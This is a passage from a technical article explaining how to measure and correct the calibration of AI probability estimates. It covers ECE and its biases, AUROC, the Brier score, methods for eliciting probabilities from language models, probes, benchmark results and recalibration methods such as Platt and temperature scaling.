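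The logarithmic score is better when small probabilities matter. Suppose 1% of a set of warnings are true and an AI gives each one a probability of 0.1%. Its expected Brier score is less than 1% worse than if it had stated 1%, but its expected logarithmic score is about 25% worse. For ordinary fact-checking with imperfect labels, the Brier score is the safer main measure.

### Measuring discrimination

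The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that the AI gave a randomly chosen true statement a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 means no discrimination, and 1 means that every true statement ranks above every false one.

The example has 470 true and 530 false statements, which make 249,100 pairs of one true and one false statement. The true statement has the higher probability in 162,000 pairs, and the two probabilities are tied in 53,100. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (162,000 + 26,550)/249,100, or about 0.76.

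The AUROC depends only on the order of the probabilities. If the AI halved all its numbers, its AUROC would still be 0.76, though its calibration would change greatly. Of the AIs compared earlier, the one that said 80% for true statements and 60% for false ones has an AUROC of 1, and the one that always said 70% has an AUROC of 0.5 and an ECE of zero. Wang and colleagues report both the ECE and the AUROC because of cases like the second. Like the ECE, the AUROC depends on which statements are in the collection, and a tester can raise it by adding ones that are obviously false.

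### How the ECE can mislead

The ECE depends on how the tester groups the statements. In the example, the natural grouping is by the four stated probabilities, which gives an ECE of 0.07. With three groups, divided at 20% and 80%, the 30% and 70% statements would be in the same group. Their mean stated probability is 50%, and 46.7% of them are true, so the ECE would drop to 0.05. With all 1,000 statements in one group, it would be 0.03. The ECE drops because errors in opposite directions can offset each other within a group, as *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) describes. The diagram is just as sensitive to the grouping. For one set of rain forecasts from Niamey, Dimitriadis and colleagues obtained drastically different diagrams with 9, 10 and 11 groups.

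The ECE can also jump when the probabilities hardly change. Suppose an AI rates every statement at 50% and half are true, so its ECE is zero. Now suppose it rates the true ones at 50.1% and the false ones at 49.9%. If each value is its own group, one group is entirely true and the other entirely false, so the ECE rises to almost 0.5. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (Chidambaram, Lee and colleagues, 2024) works out where such jumps occur. They are mainly a problem for AIs that state very fine-grained probabilities.

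A more common problem is that the ECE is biased upwards in small samples. Chance moves the share of true statements above or below the stated probability, and the ECE counts both as error. If a perfectly calibrated AI assigns 70% to each of 100 statements, the share that are true has a standard deviation of 0.046, as calculated earlier. The average absolute gap between that share and 70% is √(2/π) times the standard deviation, so the AI's ECE would average about 0.037 instead of zero.

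A perfectly calibrated AI with the same four groups as the example would have an average ECE of about 0.019 from chance alone. With 100 statements instead of 1,000, the average would be about 0.06, close to the 0.07 that the miscalibrated AI scored. Using more groups raises it further, because each group contains fewer statements. The ECEs from ConfidenceBench come from 200 questions and up to ten groups, so chance could account for a good part of them, and for the difference between 0.069 and 0.086.

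Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured the bias by simulating AIs whose true calibration error they knew. They matched the simulations to real image classifiers and found that the bias was worst for perfectly calibrated ones. Detecting a true error of 2% took more than 10,000 cases, and with fewer than 500, only errors above 10% showed up reliably. The bias also affected which correction method they would choose for a classifier. Using the standard ECE led to the same choice as a more careful estimate for only three of ten classifiers, compared with seven for a less biased version.

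### Better ways to group, and ways to avoid it

Measuring the calibration of an AI that uses only a few probabilities takes no special method, because each probability can be its own group. Błasiok and Nakkiran, who propose an alternative to grouping, say groups are very reasonable in this case. They give the example of Finnish rain forecasters who used only multiples of 10%.

For an AI that uses many probabilities, **equal-count groups** are better than equal-width groups. If most probabilities are above 90%, equal widths put most of the statements in one group and leave the others nearly empty. Roelofs and colleagues found equal-count groups consistently less biased. They also propose increasing the number of groups until the share of true statements no longer rises from each group to the next, then using the last number of groups for which it did. A tester should not split statements with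 identical probabilities between groups to make the counts equal, since the split would be arbitrary.

**Bias correction** subtracts the part of the squared gap that chance would produce. For each group, the tester takes (o − p)² and subtracts o(1 − o)/(n − 1), which estimates how much the share would vary by chance. In the example, this reduces the calibration error from 0.0058 to 0.0051. With only 100 statements and the same shares true in each group, the corrected figure would be slightly below zero. A negative error is impossible, so such a result means the test was too small to distinguish the AI from a calibrated one. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) proves that the number of statements needed grows with the number of groups if the estimate is uncorrected, but only with the square root of that number if it is corrected. Without a correction, the bias becomes negligible only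 if the groups are few relative to the number of statements, according to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026).

Błasiok and Nakkiran propose **smooth ECE**, which doesn't sort statements into groups. For each statement, the tester subtracts the stated probability from the outcome and spreads the difference over nearby probabilities with a bell-shaped curve. The smooth ECE is the total size of the resulting curve, ignoring its sign. With a wider bell, more opposite errors cancel and the total falls, so the tester uses the one width at which the total equals the width. In the example, the smooth ECE is again about 0.07, because the groups with opposite errors are 40 points apart and a bell about 7 points wide hardly mixes them.

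Smooth ECE barely changes when probabilities change slightly, such as when ratings of 50% move to 49.9% and 50.1%. Błasiok and Nakkiran prove that it has upper and lower limits set by the smallest average change in the stated probabilities that would make the AI calibrated. The choice of measure can considerably alter a comparison between models. On ConfidenceBench, Claude Opus 4.6 had a smooth ECE of 0.059 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had 0.115, a much wider difference than in their ordinary ECEs.

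*V-ECE* (2026) also avoids groups, by training a second model to predict the errors in the AI's stated probabilities. To estimate the average gap, this model only has to predict whether each probability is too high or too low, not by how much. When it gets the direction wrong, the estimate becomes less accurate in proportion to how miscalibrated the AI is at that point, so mistakes about nearly correct probabilities have little effect on it.

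*Plots of the cumulative differences between observed and expected values* (Tygert, 2020) suggests a simpler plot. The tester sorts the statements by stated probability and plots a running total of outcome minus probability. The line is roughly level where the AI is calibrated, and its slope elsewhere shows the size of the error. In the example, the line climbs to +20 over the first 500 statements and then falls to −30 at the end.

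**Isotonic diagrams**, which Dimitriadis and colleagues introduced, use groups determined by the data, assuming that statements with higher ratings are at least as likely to be true. The tester sorts the statements by stated probability and starts with one group for each distinct probability. Whenever a group has a smaller share of true statements than the one before it, the tester merges the two, repeating this until the shares never fall from one group to the next. Suppose five statements rated 20%, 40%, 50%, 80% and 90% turn out false, true, false, true and true. The 40% and 50% groups are out of order, so the tester merges them into one group in which half the statements are true. The final shares for the five statements are 0%, 50%, 50%, 100% and 100%. In the main example the shares already rise, so the four groups stay as they are.

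The method also makes the three-part split of the Brier score useful for AIs that rarely repeat a probability. If every statement gets a different probability, each is its own group, so the resolution cancels the uncertainty and the "calibration error" is the whole Brier score. Dimitriadis and colleagues avoid this by calculating the terms from the merged groups. When the shares rise from group to group, as in the example, the results equal Murphy's.

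These diagrams come with two kinds of uncertainty band. A consistency band lies around the diagonal and shows where a calibrated AI's curve would probably fall. A confidence band lies around the observed curve and shows where the true curve probably is. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) extends the diagrams and consistency bands to other kinds of forecast, such as forecasts of an average.

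### Testing whether the gap could be chance

The bootstrap is a resampling method that shows how much a result could vary. The tester draws 1,000 statements at random from the original 1,000, allowing repeats, and recalculates the measure. After many such draws, the spread of the results indicates the uncertainty. This works well for the Brier score and the AUROC but is less suitable for the ECE, because each new sample adds more chance variation and pushes the ECE up further.

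To check whether chance could explain an AI's expected calibration error (ECE), a tester can keep the stated probabilities and simulate the outcomes, giving each 70% statement a 70% chance of being true, and so on. Repeating the simulation shows the range of ECEs a calibrated AI would get. In the example, a calibrated AI's ECE would exceed 0.035 in fewer than one test in 20, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the measured ECE of 0.07.

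Formal tests reach the same conclusion by calculation. The Spiegelhalter z statistic, which Lane includes in his review, compares the Brier score with the one a calibrated AI should expect. With c for the stated probability and y for the outcome,

z = Σ (y − c)(1 − 2c) / √(Σ (1 − 2c)² c(1 − c)),

where the sums run over all the statements. A calibrated AI that stated the example's probabilities would expect squared errors totalling 162. The actual total was 202, so the top of the fraction is 40. The bottom is 6.6, which makes z about 6.1. A calibrated AI would produce a value beyond ±1.96 only 5% of the time. With 100 statements and the same shares, z would be 1.92, and the AI would narrowly pass.

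This test misses some errors. It gives no weight to statements rated at 50%, since 1 − 2c is then zero, and overconfidence at one level can cancel underconfidence at another. Lane reports that it was less sensitive than the Hosmer–Lemeshow test when researchers deliberately disrupted a classifier's calibration. The Hosmer–Lemeshow test adds up n(o − p)²/(p(1 − p)) over the groups, so errors in different groups can't cancel. In the example the total is 43.7, and a calibrated AI would exceed 9.5 only 5% of the time. However, the result depends on how the statements are grouped, as it does for the ECE.

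An AI may pass a calibration test only because the sample was small. Failing may not matter either, because no real AI is perfectly calibrated and, as Lane notes, a large enough sample will always expose some discrepancy. With a million statements, an AI that was off by half a percentage point would fail. The size of the error, with its margin of uncertainty, is more useful than whether the AI passed. The usual tests and bands also assume that the statements are independent.

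### What a credible report contains

A report on an AI's calibration should first describe the collection and give its base rate, without which nobody can judge the other figures. It should include the reliability diagram, with the number of statements and an interval for each point. It also needs a proper score, preferably next to the score for always stating the base rate, and a measure of discrimination such as the AUROC. If it gives an ECE, it should explain how the tester chose the groups and what a calibrated AI would have scored by chance. For the example, the main figures would fit in a few lines:

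- 1,000 statements, base rate 47%
- Brier score 0.202 (0.249 for always stating the base rate)
- AUROC 0.76
- ECE 0.07 in four groups (about 0.02 expected by chance)
- Mean confidence 78%, accuracy 71%

Even a study that only compares ways of improving calibration should report discrimination, meaning how much the probabilities vary with the outcome. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) found that smooth ECE diagrams made it hard to choose between two correction methods because they didn't show how much discrimination remained after correction. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) likewise uses the reliability diagram for only the calibration part of a fuller evaluation.

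Testers can also publish the stated probability and outcome for every statement, even if the statements must stay private. Anyone who doubts the choice of groups can then try different groups.

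## Getting a probability from a language model

A language model produces text, so getting a probability from it requires choosing a method. The five main methods can give very different numbers for the same model and statement.

| Method | Access needed | Cost per statement | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the word "true" | The model's word probabilities | One word of output | Later training can distort it |
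| Stated percentage | Any model | A few words of output | Often too high |
| Agreement among repeated answers | Any model | Ten or more answers | A repeated mistake looks like certainty |
| Probe | The model's internal signals, and thousands of labelled examples | Almost nothing once trained | Less reliable on new kinds of statement |
| Average of several models or prompts | Any models | One answer for each | Models share mistakes |

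### The probability of the word "true"

A language model writes by calculating a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. A tester can show it a statement, ask whether it is true or false, and read the probability of "true" before the model writes anything. Other words get some of the probability too, so the tester divides:

P(statement is true) = P("true") / (P("true") + P("false")).

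If the model gives "true" a probability of 0.56, "false" 0.24, and other words such as "It" the remaining 0.20, the result is 0.56/(0.56 + 0.24), or 70%. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) compute their final forecasts this way, using "yes" and "no".

This method takes very little computation and gives fine-grained probabilities, but many companies don't reveal their models' token probabilities. It also works only if the possible answers are fixed. Lin, Hilton and Evans point out that the probability of a freely worded answer reflects uncertainty about the wording as well as about the claim. A model with high confidence that absinthe is a drink may divide its probability among "a spirit", "a strong drink" and "an alcoholic drink", so each wording gets a lower probability than the claim itself.

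Many current models reason in writing before they answer, which can make the probability of "true" too extreme. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) compared the answers of Eternis-Forecaster 32B, an open model trained for forecasting, with and without reasoning. Reasoning raised the probability of the leading answer on about two-thirds of the questions. But when the model's immediate answer was wrong, the model corrected it after reasoning only 4% of the time and gave the same wrong answer 72% of the time.

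### Asking for a percentage

The simplest method is to ask the model for a number. For ConfidenceBench, ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked models for a whole number from 0 to 100 and told them that 100 means complete certainty, 50 a coin flip and 25 a random guess among the four options.

In 2022 it was unclear whether probabilities obtained from language models would mean anything. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) asked models whether answers they had proposed were correct, and used the probability of the word "True". *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) summarises the research of that period as showing that large models trained only to predict text had remarkably well-calibrated probabilities. Also in 2022, Lin, Hilton and Evans trained GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to write a confidence such as "90%" next to its answers to arithmetic problems. These percentages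 were well calibrated on the kinds of problem used in training and moderately well calibrated on other kinds. The sums that are hard for GPT-3 differ from those that are hard for people, so it could not have achieved this by copying how people express doubt.

Companies then began turning such models into chatbots through post-training, which rewards the answers that people prefer. OpenAI reported in 2023 that post-training had damaged the calibration of GPT-4's token probabilities. Tian and colleagues suggest this happens because a model is rewarded for putting its probability on the preferred answer, not for matching how often each answer is right.

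Asking for a percentage recovered some of the lost calibration. On 1,000 trivia questions, the model behind ChatGPT had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.164 using the probability of "True", which had to be estimated from repeated answers. The ECE was 0.140 using agreement among ten answers and 0.068 using a stated percentage. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, the same methods gave 0.470, 0.451 and 0.389, so the stated percentage still had the lowest error, though all three errors were large. Asking for four guesses, each with its own probability, reduced the error from 0.389 to 0.203.

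Newer models have replaced all of those that Tian and colleagues tested, and later work has found better methods than asking the model for a probability. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) combines the model's token probabilities with the consistency of its reasoning. On three fact-checking datasets, this gave a lower ECE than stated confidence for both open and proprietary models.

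### When the model answers a different question

A model may give its confidence in its own answer when the tester wanted the probability that the statement is true. In an example from *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a model is given the statement that the Sahara is the largest desert and answers "False" with a confidence of 0.85. A program that recorded this as an 85% probability that the statement is true would reverse the model's answer.

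This probably happened in KalshiBench (Nel, 2025, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*), a test built from 300 questions on Kalshi, an American exchange where people bet on events. The prompt asked for a "yes" or "no" and then for the model's confidence that the answer was "yes". OpenAI's GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave a number below 50% only once. It was almost certainly giving its confidence in whichever answer it chose, so the scoring treated a "no" at 95% confidence as a 95% probability of "yes".

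Nel reports an ECE of 0.395 for GPT-5.2, the worst of five models, and concludes that extended reasoning harms calibration. But GPT-5.2's numbers averaged 80% and it was right 65% of the time, so if the numbers are read as confidence in its answers, it was still clearly overconfident, but by about 15 points instead of nearly 40. Three of the other models show the same mismatch to a lesser degree. Claude Opus 4.5, which had the best ECE at 0.120, answered "no" 191 times and gave 177 numbers below 50%, so part of its lead probably came from following the prompt. Newer models have since replaced all five.

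A tester can avoid this problem by asking only for the probability that the statement is true, or can ask for a verdict as well and check that the two agree. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) finds that verdicts and stated confidence agree better in models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro than in their predecessors when the task is to judge whether a text supports a claim. However, a model whose verdicts always match its stated confidence can still be overconfident.

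### Counting agreement among repeated answers

A tester can also ask the same question many times and count the answers. If the model says "true" in seven of ten attempts, the probability is 70%. This works with any model, but it requires ten answers instead of one and is imprecise. Even if a model has a 70% chance of saying "true" each time, the share of "true" answers in ten attempts has a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. More attempts reduce this noise, but they don't correct a model's tendency to say "true" too often or too rarely. Tian and colleagues tried 20 answers instead of 10 and found no meaningful improvement in calibration.

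The amount of agreement also depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how much the model's answers vary. Sarfati and colleagues asked Eternis-Forecaster 8B, the smaller version of the forecasting model, 296 questions ten times each at ten temperatures. As they raised the temperature from 0.2 to about 1.6, the average share of attempts that gave the most common answer fell from 66% to 30%, while accuracy stayed at about 37%. If agreement were used as the probability, this model would look badly overconfident at a low temperature and slightly underconfident at a high one.

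The most serious weakness is that a model can make the same mistake every time. If it has learned a popular misconception, it may give the same wrong answer all ten times, which helps explain the poor results on TruthfulQA. Open questions also require a way to decide which answers mean the same thing. Tian and colleagues used another language model for this, which can also make mistakes.

### Training a probe

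As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to predict whether the model's answer is right. To build one, a researcher runs the model on thousands of questions with known answers, records the activations at one layer, and finds the weights that best predict which answers are right. A simple probe calculates

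score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b, and probability = 1/(1 + e^(−score)),

where the x's are activations and the w's and b are the values it has learned. A score of 0 gives 50%, and a score of 0.85 gives about 70%.

Once trained, the probe needs almost no extra computation, because the model calculates the activations anyway. But it requires labelled data and access to the model's internals, so an outsider can't build one for a closed model such as ChatGPT or Claude.

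Sarfati and colleagues compared a probe with stated percentages on 3,020 answers from Eternis-Forecaster 8B. Answers with a stated probability of 93% were right 70% of the time, and those with 75% were right 44% of the time. The probe was better calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the stated percentages. The two methods were about equally good at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.756 for the probe and 0.758 for the percentages.

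The comparison favoured the probe, because it had learned from labelled answers and the stated percentages had not been adjusted. The percentages separated right answers from wrong ones as well as the probe did, so recalibrating them on the same labelled answers would probably have achieved much of the improvement.

The results for two other open models are stronger evidence for probes:

| Model | ECE, stated | ECE, probe | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe |
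|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.093 | 0.044 | 0.758 | 0.756 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 | 0.691 | 0.783 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 | 0.669 | 0.768 |

The probe found information about accuracy that GLM-4.5-Air's stated percentages lacked. This is less certain for GLM-4.7-Flash, because after the researchers removed cases in which the written reasoning had already revealed the answer, the remaining difference in AUROC could be due to chance.

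Probes lose some of their advantage on unfamiliar material. On questions based on Al Jazeera's reporting, which differed from the training questions, the Eternis probe had an ECE of 0.140, compared with 0.178 for the stated percentages. On competition mathematics, the percentages stated by a model trained to give calibrated confidence had, after recalibration, a slightly lower ECE (0.125) than the probe (0.143).

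A probe's calibration also depends on its design. Sarfati and colleagues tried all 36 layers of Eternis-Forecaster 8B and three probe designs, one of which discriminated well but was persistently overconfident. A probe therefore needs its own calibration test, on data not used to choose it.

The experiments also suggest that skipping the reasoning could save money. A probe predicted accuracy about as well at the end of the question as after the reasoning. When the researchers made the 32B version answer immediately, it stated almost the same confidence as after reasoning, and on 67% of questions it gave its usual answer. Each answer was 50 to 70 times cheaper, and accuracy fell by only 1.9 percentage points. The questions asked for forecasts, though, and accuracy may fall much more on statements that need a long calculation.

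### Whether a model knows more than it says

If a probe can predict a model's mistakes better than the model's own percentages do, the model has information that those percentages don't reflect. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for an explanation in three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained one probe to predict a model's accuracy on a question and another to predict its stated confidence. Each probe's weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, so the researchers could measure the angle between the two directions.

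Cosine similarity is 1 if two directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In Qwen2.5-7B, the similarity between the accuracy probe's direction and the confidence probe's direction was below 0.04 at every layer. Both probes worked on new questions, where the accuracy probe explained 55% of the variation in its target and the confidence probe 85%. The model therefore seems to represent how likely it is to be right separately from how confident it says it is.

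The second direction also affects the model's stated confidence. When Miao and Ungar pushed the activations of another model, Mistral-7B, along the confidence direction, its average stated confidence on the same mathematics problems rose from 65% to 99%. Pushing the other way lowered it to 23%.

Zhao and colleagues found further evidence of separate machinery in two 3-billion-parameter models. For questions that a model had answered wrongly but confidently, they traced its bias toward high numbers to a small group of components. Cutting 3,000 of the model's internal connections, fewer than 0.6% of the total, removed 74–79% of that bias.

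The angle alone is weaker evidence than it seems. In a space with thousands of dimensions, probes for two related quantities can easily have weights that are almost at right angles, and Miao and Ungar trained their two probes on responses to different prompts. They got different results when they measured the angle a second way, by comparing average activations for high and low confidence with those for high and low accuracy. The similarity reached +0.26 when a model only had to rate its chances, but fell as low as −0.63 when it solved the problem and rated itself in the same reply, which means the two signals were partly opposed.

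This suggests asking for the confidence separately, but other evidence doesn't clearly support that, so a tester should try asking for it both separately and together with the answer. On trivia questions, Tian and colleagues found that ChatGPT's ECE was 0.068 when it gave its answer and confidence together, and 0.131 when they asked for the confidence afterwards. The experiments aren't quite comparable, because ChatGPT had its answer in context when it rated it, while the smaller models rated their chances of being right without giving an answer.

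Stated confidence can reflect a model's internal information, as it did in Eternis-Forecaster 8B. The model's stated percentages ranked its answers as well as a probe did, though they were on the wrong scale. Its developers had trained it to forecast, which may have connected them to that information. All these experiments used fairly small open models, so it is unclear how far the results apply to the largest closed ones.

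### Averaging several answers, prompts or models

Averaging reduces the squared error because errors in different directions partly cancel. Suppose one model gives a true statement 60% and another gives it 80%. Their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, an average of 0.10, but the squared error of their 70% average is only 0.09. This always holds, whatever the outcome:

average squared error = squared error of the average + variance of the probabilities.

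In the example, 0.10 = 0.09 + 0.01. The gain from averaging equals the variance of the probabilities, so it is largest when they are most spread out and zero when they are identical.

Yuan and colleagues averaged ten forecasts for each ForecastBench question from a system that combined GPT-5.1 with a news search. Averaging lowered the system's Brier score by 6.6%, from 0.152 to about 0.142, at ten times the cost. A tester can also vary the prompt. In SteerConf, a 2025 method that Miao and Ungar compare with their own, the tester asks the model for its confidence under instructions ranging from cautious to confident and combines the results.

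Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, which limits how much variety they add. In the World Cup study described earlier, Ding and colleagues report that the four AI systems nearly always backed the same result and that none had a better Brier score than the betting market. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave leading models from six companies the same 41 questions about a collection of financial documents. Across pairs of models, the average correlation in which questions they got right was 0.43, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. A provisional correction to the grading lowered this to 0.21, still above 0.

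Averaging also moves extreme probabilities towards the middle. This helps if the models are overconfident, but if they are well calibrated and disagree, their average is usually underconfident. Someone who averages should therefore test the calibration of the average as well as that of each model.

### Checking a statement against its negation

A statement and its negation can't both be true, and one of them must be, so their probabilities should add up to 100%. Checking this takes one more question and doesn't require knowing whether the statement is true. If a model gives 70% to "The treaty was signed in 1648" and 45% to "The treaty was not signed in 1648", the total is 115%, so at least one of the numbers is wrong. Totals regularly above 100% suggest that the model tends to agree with whatever it reads, and totals regularly below 100% suggest that it tends to disagree.

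The second statement has to be the exact negation of the first. The negation of "All swans are white" is "Not all swans are white". It is not "No swans are white", because that statement and the original are both false if only some swans are white.

Yuan and colleagues applied this test to their GPT-5.1 system and found an average squared violation of 0.047. If a violation is the amount by which a pair's total differs from 100%, the typical gap is about 22 percentage points. This is a large inconsistency for a system whose forecasts were much better than chance overall.

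A simple repair is to average the statement's probability with the one its negation implies. In the treaty example, these are 70% and 55%, so the statement gets 62.5% and the negation gets 37.5%. Yuan and colleagues tested a general version of this repair, which also covered sets of more than two alternatives and events that imply one another. It removed every inconsistency and improved the Brier score by 2.8%. Training a small model to compare the reasoning behind related forecasts improved the score by 9.3%. When they asked a model without this training to reconcile the forecasts, it made them consistent but worsened the score by 4%.

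A model's probabilities for a statement and its negation should add up to 100%, but passing this test is only weak evidence of good calibration. A model that gives every statement 50% always passes, as does one that gives a false statement 99% and its negation 1%. A similar test works across languages, because a statement and its translation should get the same probability. The collection that *Truth in Contrast* (2026) uses would suit this test, because it contains 48,680 true and false statements with matching translations in eight languages.

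### What ConfidenceBench found

ConfidenceBench compares stated percentages across 15 models. Each model answered the 200 multiple-choice questions three times. One human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, answered them once. Brier scores ranged from 0.103 to 0.367. The last column here shows what each would have scored by always stating its overall accuracy as its confidence.

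| | Brier score | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score for always stating own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 0.105 | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 0.117 | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.179 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.213 | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.212 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.251 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.244 |
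| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.247 |

ffrench-Constant and colleagues call Claude Opus 4.6 the best-calibrated model because it had the lowest Brier score before rounding, although that score also rewards discrimination. By ECE, the human did best and GPT-5 Standard was marginally ahead of Claude. Claude Opus 4.6 was also underconfident on all four types of question, so someone who took its percentages at face value would have trusted it too little. The human improved most on the last column, by 0.103, compared with 0.079 for Claude. With only one volunteer, this says little about people in general.

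Five of the models scored worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and stating 25% each time, but that baseline is misleading. A model that is right 60% of the time and always says 60% is perfectly calibrated and much more useful than a random guesser, yet it scores 0.24. Random guessing scores better because it is wrong three times in four, which makes its outcomes easier to predict. The last column is a fairer comparison. By that standard, Claude Opus 4.1, one of the five, did reasonably well, with 0.191 against 0.220.

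More reasoning helped GPT-5 up to a point. Its Brier score was 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high effort, and the last two are too close to tell apart. Newer versions have since replaced all the leading models in ConfidenceBench, so its results are a better guide to how calibration varies between models than to how far to trust a current model's 70%.

### Measurements on newer models

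Sánchez's test of financial documents included two later models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Each answered the 41 questions three times. When given only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol reported at least 90% confidence in all 123 of its answers. Its average confidence was 98.5%, but only 82.9% of the answers were right. Because all its confidence scores were so close to 100%, they also did little to help identify the wrong answers.

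Claude Fable 5 gave 97 answers a confidence of 90% or more. Its calibration on these was almost perfect, with an average confidence of 94.5% and 94.8% of the answers right. But its confidence in another 20 answers averaged 86.2%, and only 65% of those were right. When Sánchez added irrelevant documents, Fable's most confident answers were right 88.9% of the time, at an average confidence of 93.5%. The automatic grading rejected some correct answers, for example because a date was in a different format, so these figures probably overstate the models' overconfidence a little.

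Models can be much more overconfident about their own future success. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose unsolved conjectures in geometry that it had at least a 50% chance of settling (*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, 2026). After the researchers removed unclear and already solved problems, 87 remained. The model gave itself an average chance of 62% of solving each one, but it solved only nine, or 10%. Selecting problems by the model's own ratings doesn't distort the result, as noted earlier, but the test covers only ratings of 50% or more.

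Its ratings were still useful for deciding what to try first. The model solved four (24%) of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or higher, compared with five (7%) of the other 70. The AUROC was 0.71, but this figure is very uncertain because there were only nine successes.

Forecasting tests show how much a model's accuracy depends on the information it has. Li and colleagues asked models about events on Polymarket without letting them search. Four Claude models, from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.6, had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192, only slightly better than the score of about 0.216 from always stating the base rate. Newer versions were no better than older ones, and Opus 4.6 was slightly worse than Opus 4.1. Later models have since replaced all four.

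Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, tested more recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 287 yes-or-no questions. They asked about events after 1 July 2026 and screened out search results published after that date. Searching improved the Brier scores of all eight models that could search. The best model's Brier score was about 0.17, only about 31% lower than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. On the 54 questions that had a market price, the leading models did about as well as the market.

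The same test included two models whose developers had trained them specifically to give calibrated probabilities. Neither model could search for information, and both scored little better than always answering 50%. Even a model trained to express its uncertainty accurately needs evidence to tell which events will happen.

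## Correcting probabilities that are too high or too low

If an AI's 90% statements are true only 80% of the time, the simplest remedy is recalibration, which means reporting 80% whenever the AI says 90%. A tester uses statements already known to be true or false to learn what should replace each stated probability, then makes the same replacements for new statements. Recalibration doesn't change the AI, so it works even for closed models. The other remedy is to train the model to state better probabilities. This requires access to the model, but it can also make the model better at separating true statements from false ones.

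### Four ways to adjust the numbers

**Histogram binning** puts statements with similar ratings in a group and replaces each rating with the share of the group that is true:

corrected probability = true statements in the group / all statements in the group.

In the 1,000-statement example, 10% becomes 15%, 30% becomes 33%, 70% becomes 60% and 90% becomes 80%, which lowers the Brier score from 0.202 to 0.196. Every group needs enough labelled statements. If a group contains only five statements and all are true, binning changes its rating to 100%. A common safeguard is to add one imaginary true statement and one false one to each group, which would make this group's rating 6/7, or 86%.

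*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) describes **isotonic regression** as binning with boundaries learned from the data. The tester merges groups as for an isotonic diagram. In the example, isotonic regression gives the same corrections as binning. It overfits small samples badly because a group at either end can contain a single statement, and the method then corrects that statement's rating to 0% or 100%.

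**Platt scaling**, which John Platt introduced in 1999, fits a smooth curve with two adjustable numbers, a and b:

corrected probability = 1/(1 + e^−(az + b)), where z = ln(p/(1 − p)).

Here p is the stated probability and z is its log-odds, which is 0 at 50%, 0.85 at 70% and −0.85 at 30%. A value of a below 1 pulls ratings towards 50%, which corrects overconfidence, and b moves them all up or down. The tester chooses the a and b that give the best average logarithmic score on the labelled statements. In the example, a is 0.69 and b is −0.15, so the corrected log-odds for a 70% rating are 0.69 × 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.44, which converts back to 61%. Ratings of exactly 0% or 100% have infinite log-odds, so the tester must first limit ratings to a range such as 1% to 99%.

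**Temperature scaling** has only one adjustable number, T:

corrected probability = 1/(1 + e^−(z/T)).

Temperature scaling with a T above 1 pulls ratings towards 50%, and the best T for the example AI is 1.45. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) proposed the method for classifiers with many possible answers. Temperature scaling leaves a rating of 50% unchanged, so it can't correct an AI whose ratings are all too high. The example AI slightly overstates the chance of truth on average, so the method lowers its 70% ratings to 64% instead of the correct 60%.

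| Correction | 10% | 30% | 70% | 90% | Brier score, same statements | New statements, fitted on 1,000 | New statements, fitted on 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 30% | 70% | 90% | 0.202 | 0.202 | 0.202 |
| Histogram binning | 15% | 33% | 60% | 80% | 0.196 | 0.197 | 0.204 |
| Platt scaling | 16% | 32% | 61% | 80% | 0.196 | 0.197 | 0.200 |
| Temperature scaling | 18% | 36% | 64% | 82% | 0.197 | 0.197 | 0.199 |

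The last two columns are approximate averages, assuming that the shares observed in the example are the AI's real ones and that the tester fits each correction on a random sample of 1,000 or 100 statements.

### Why the gain needs fresh statements

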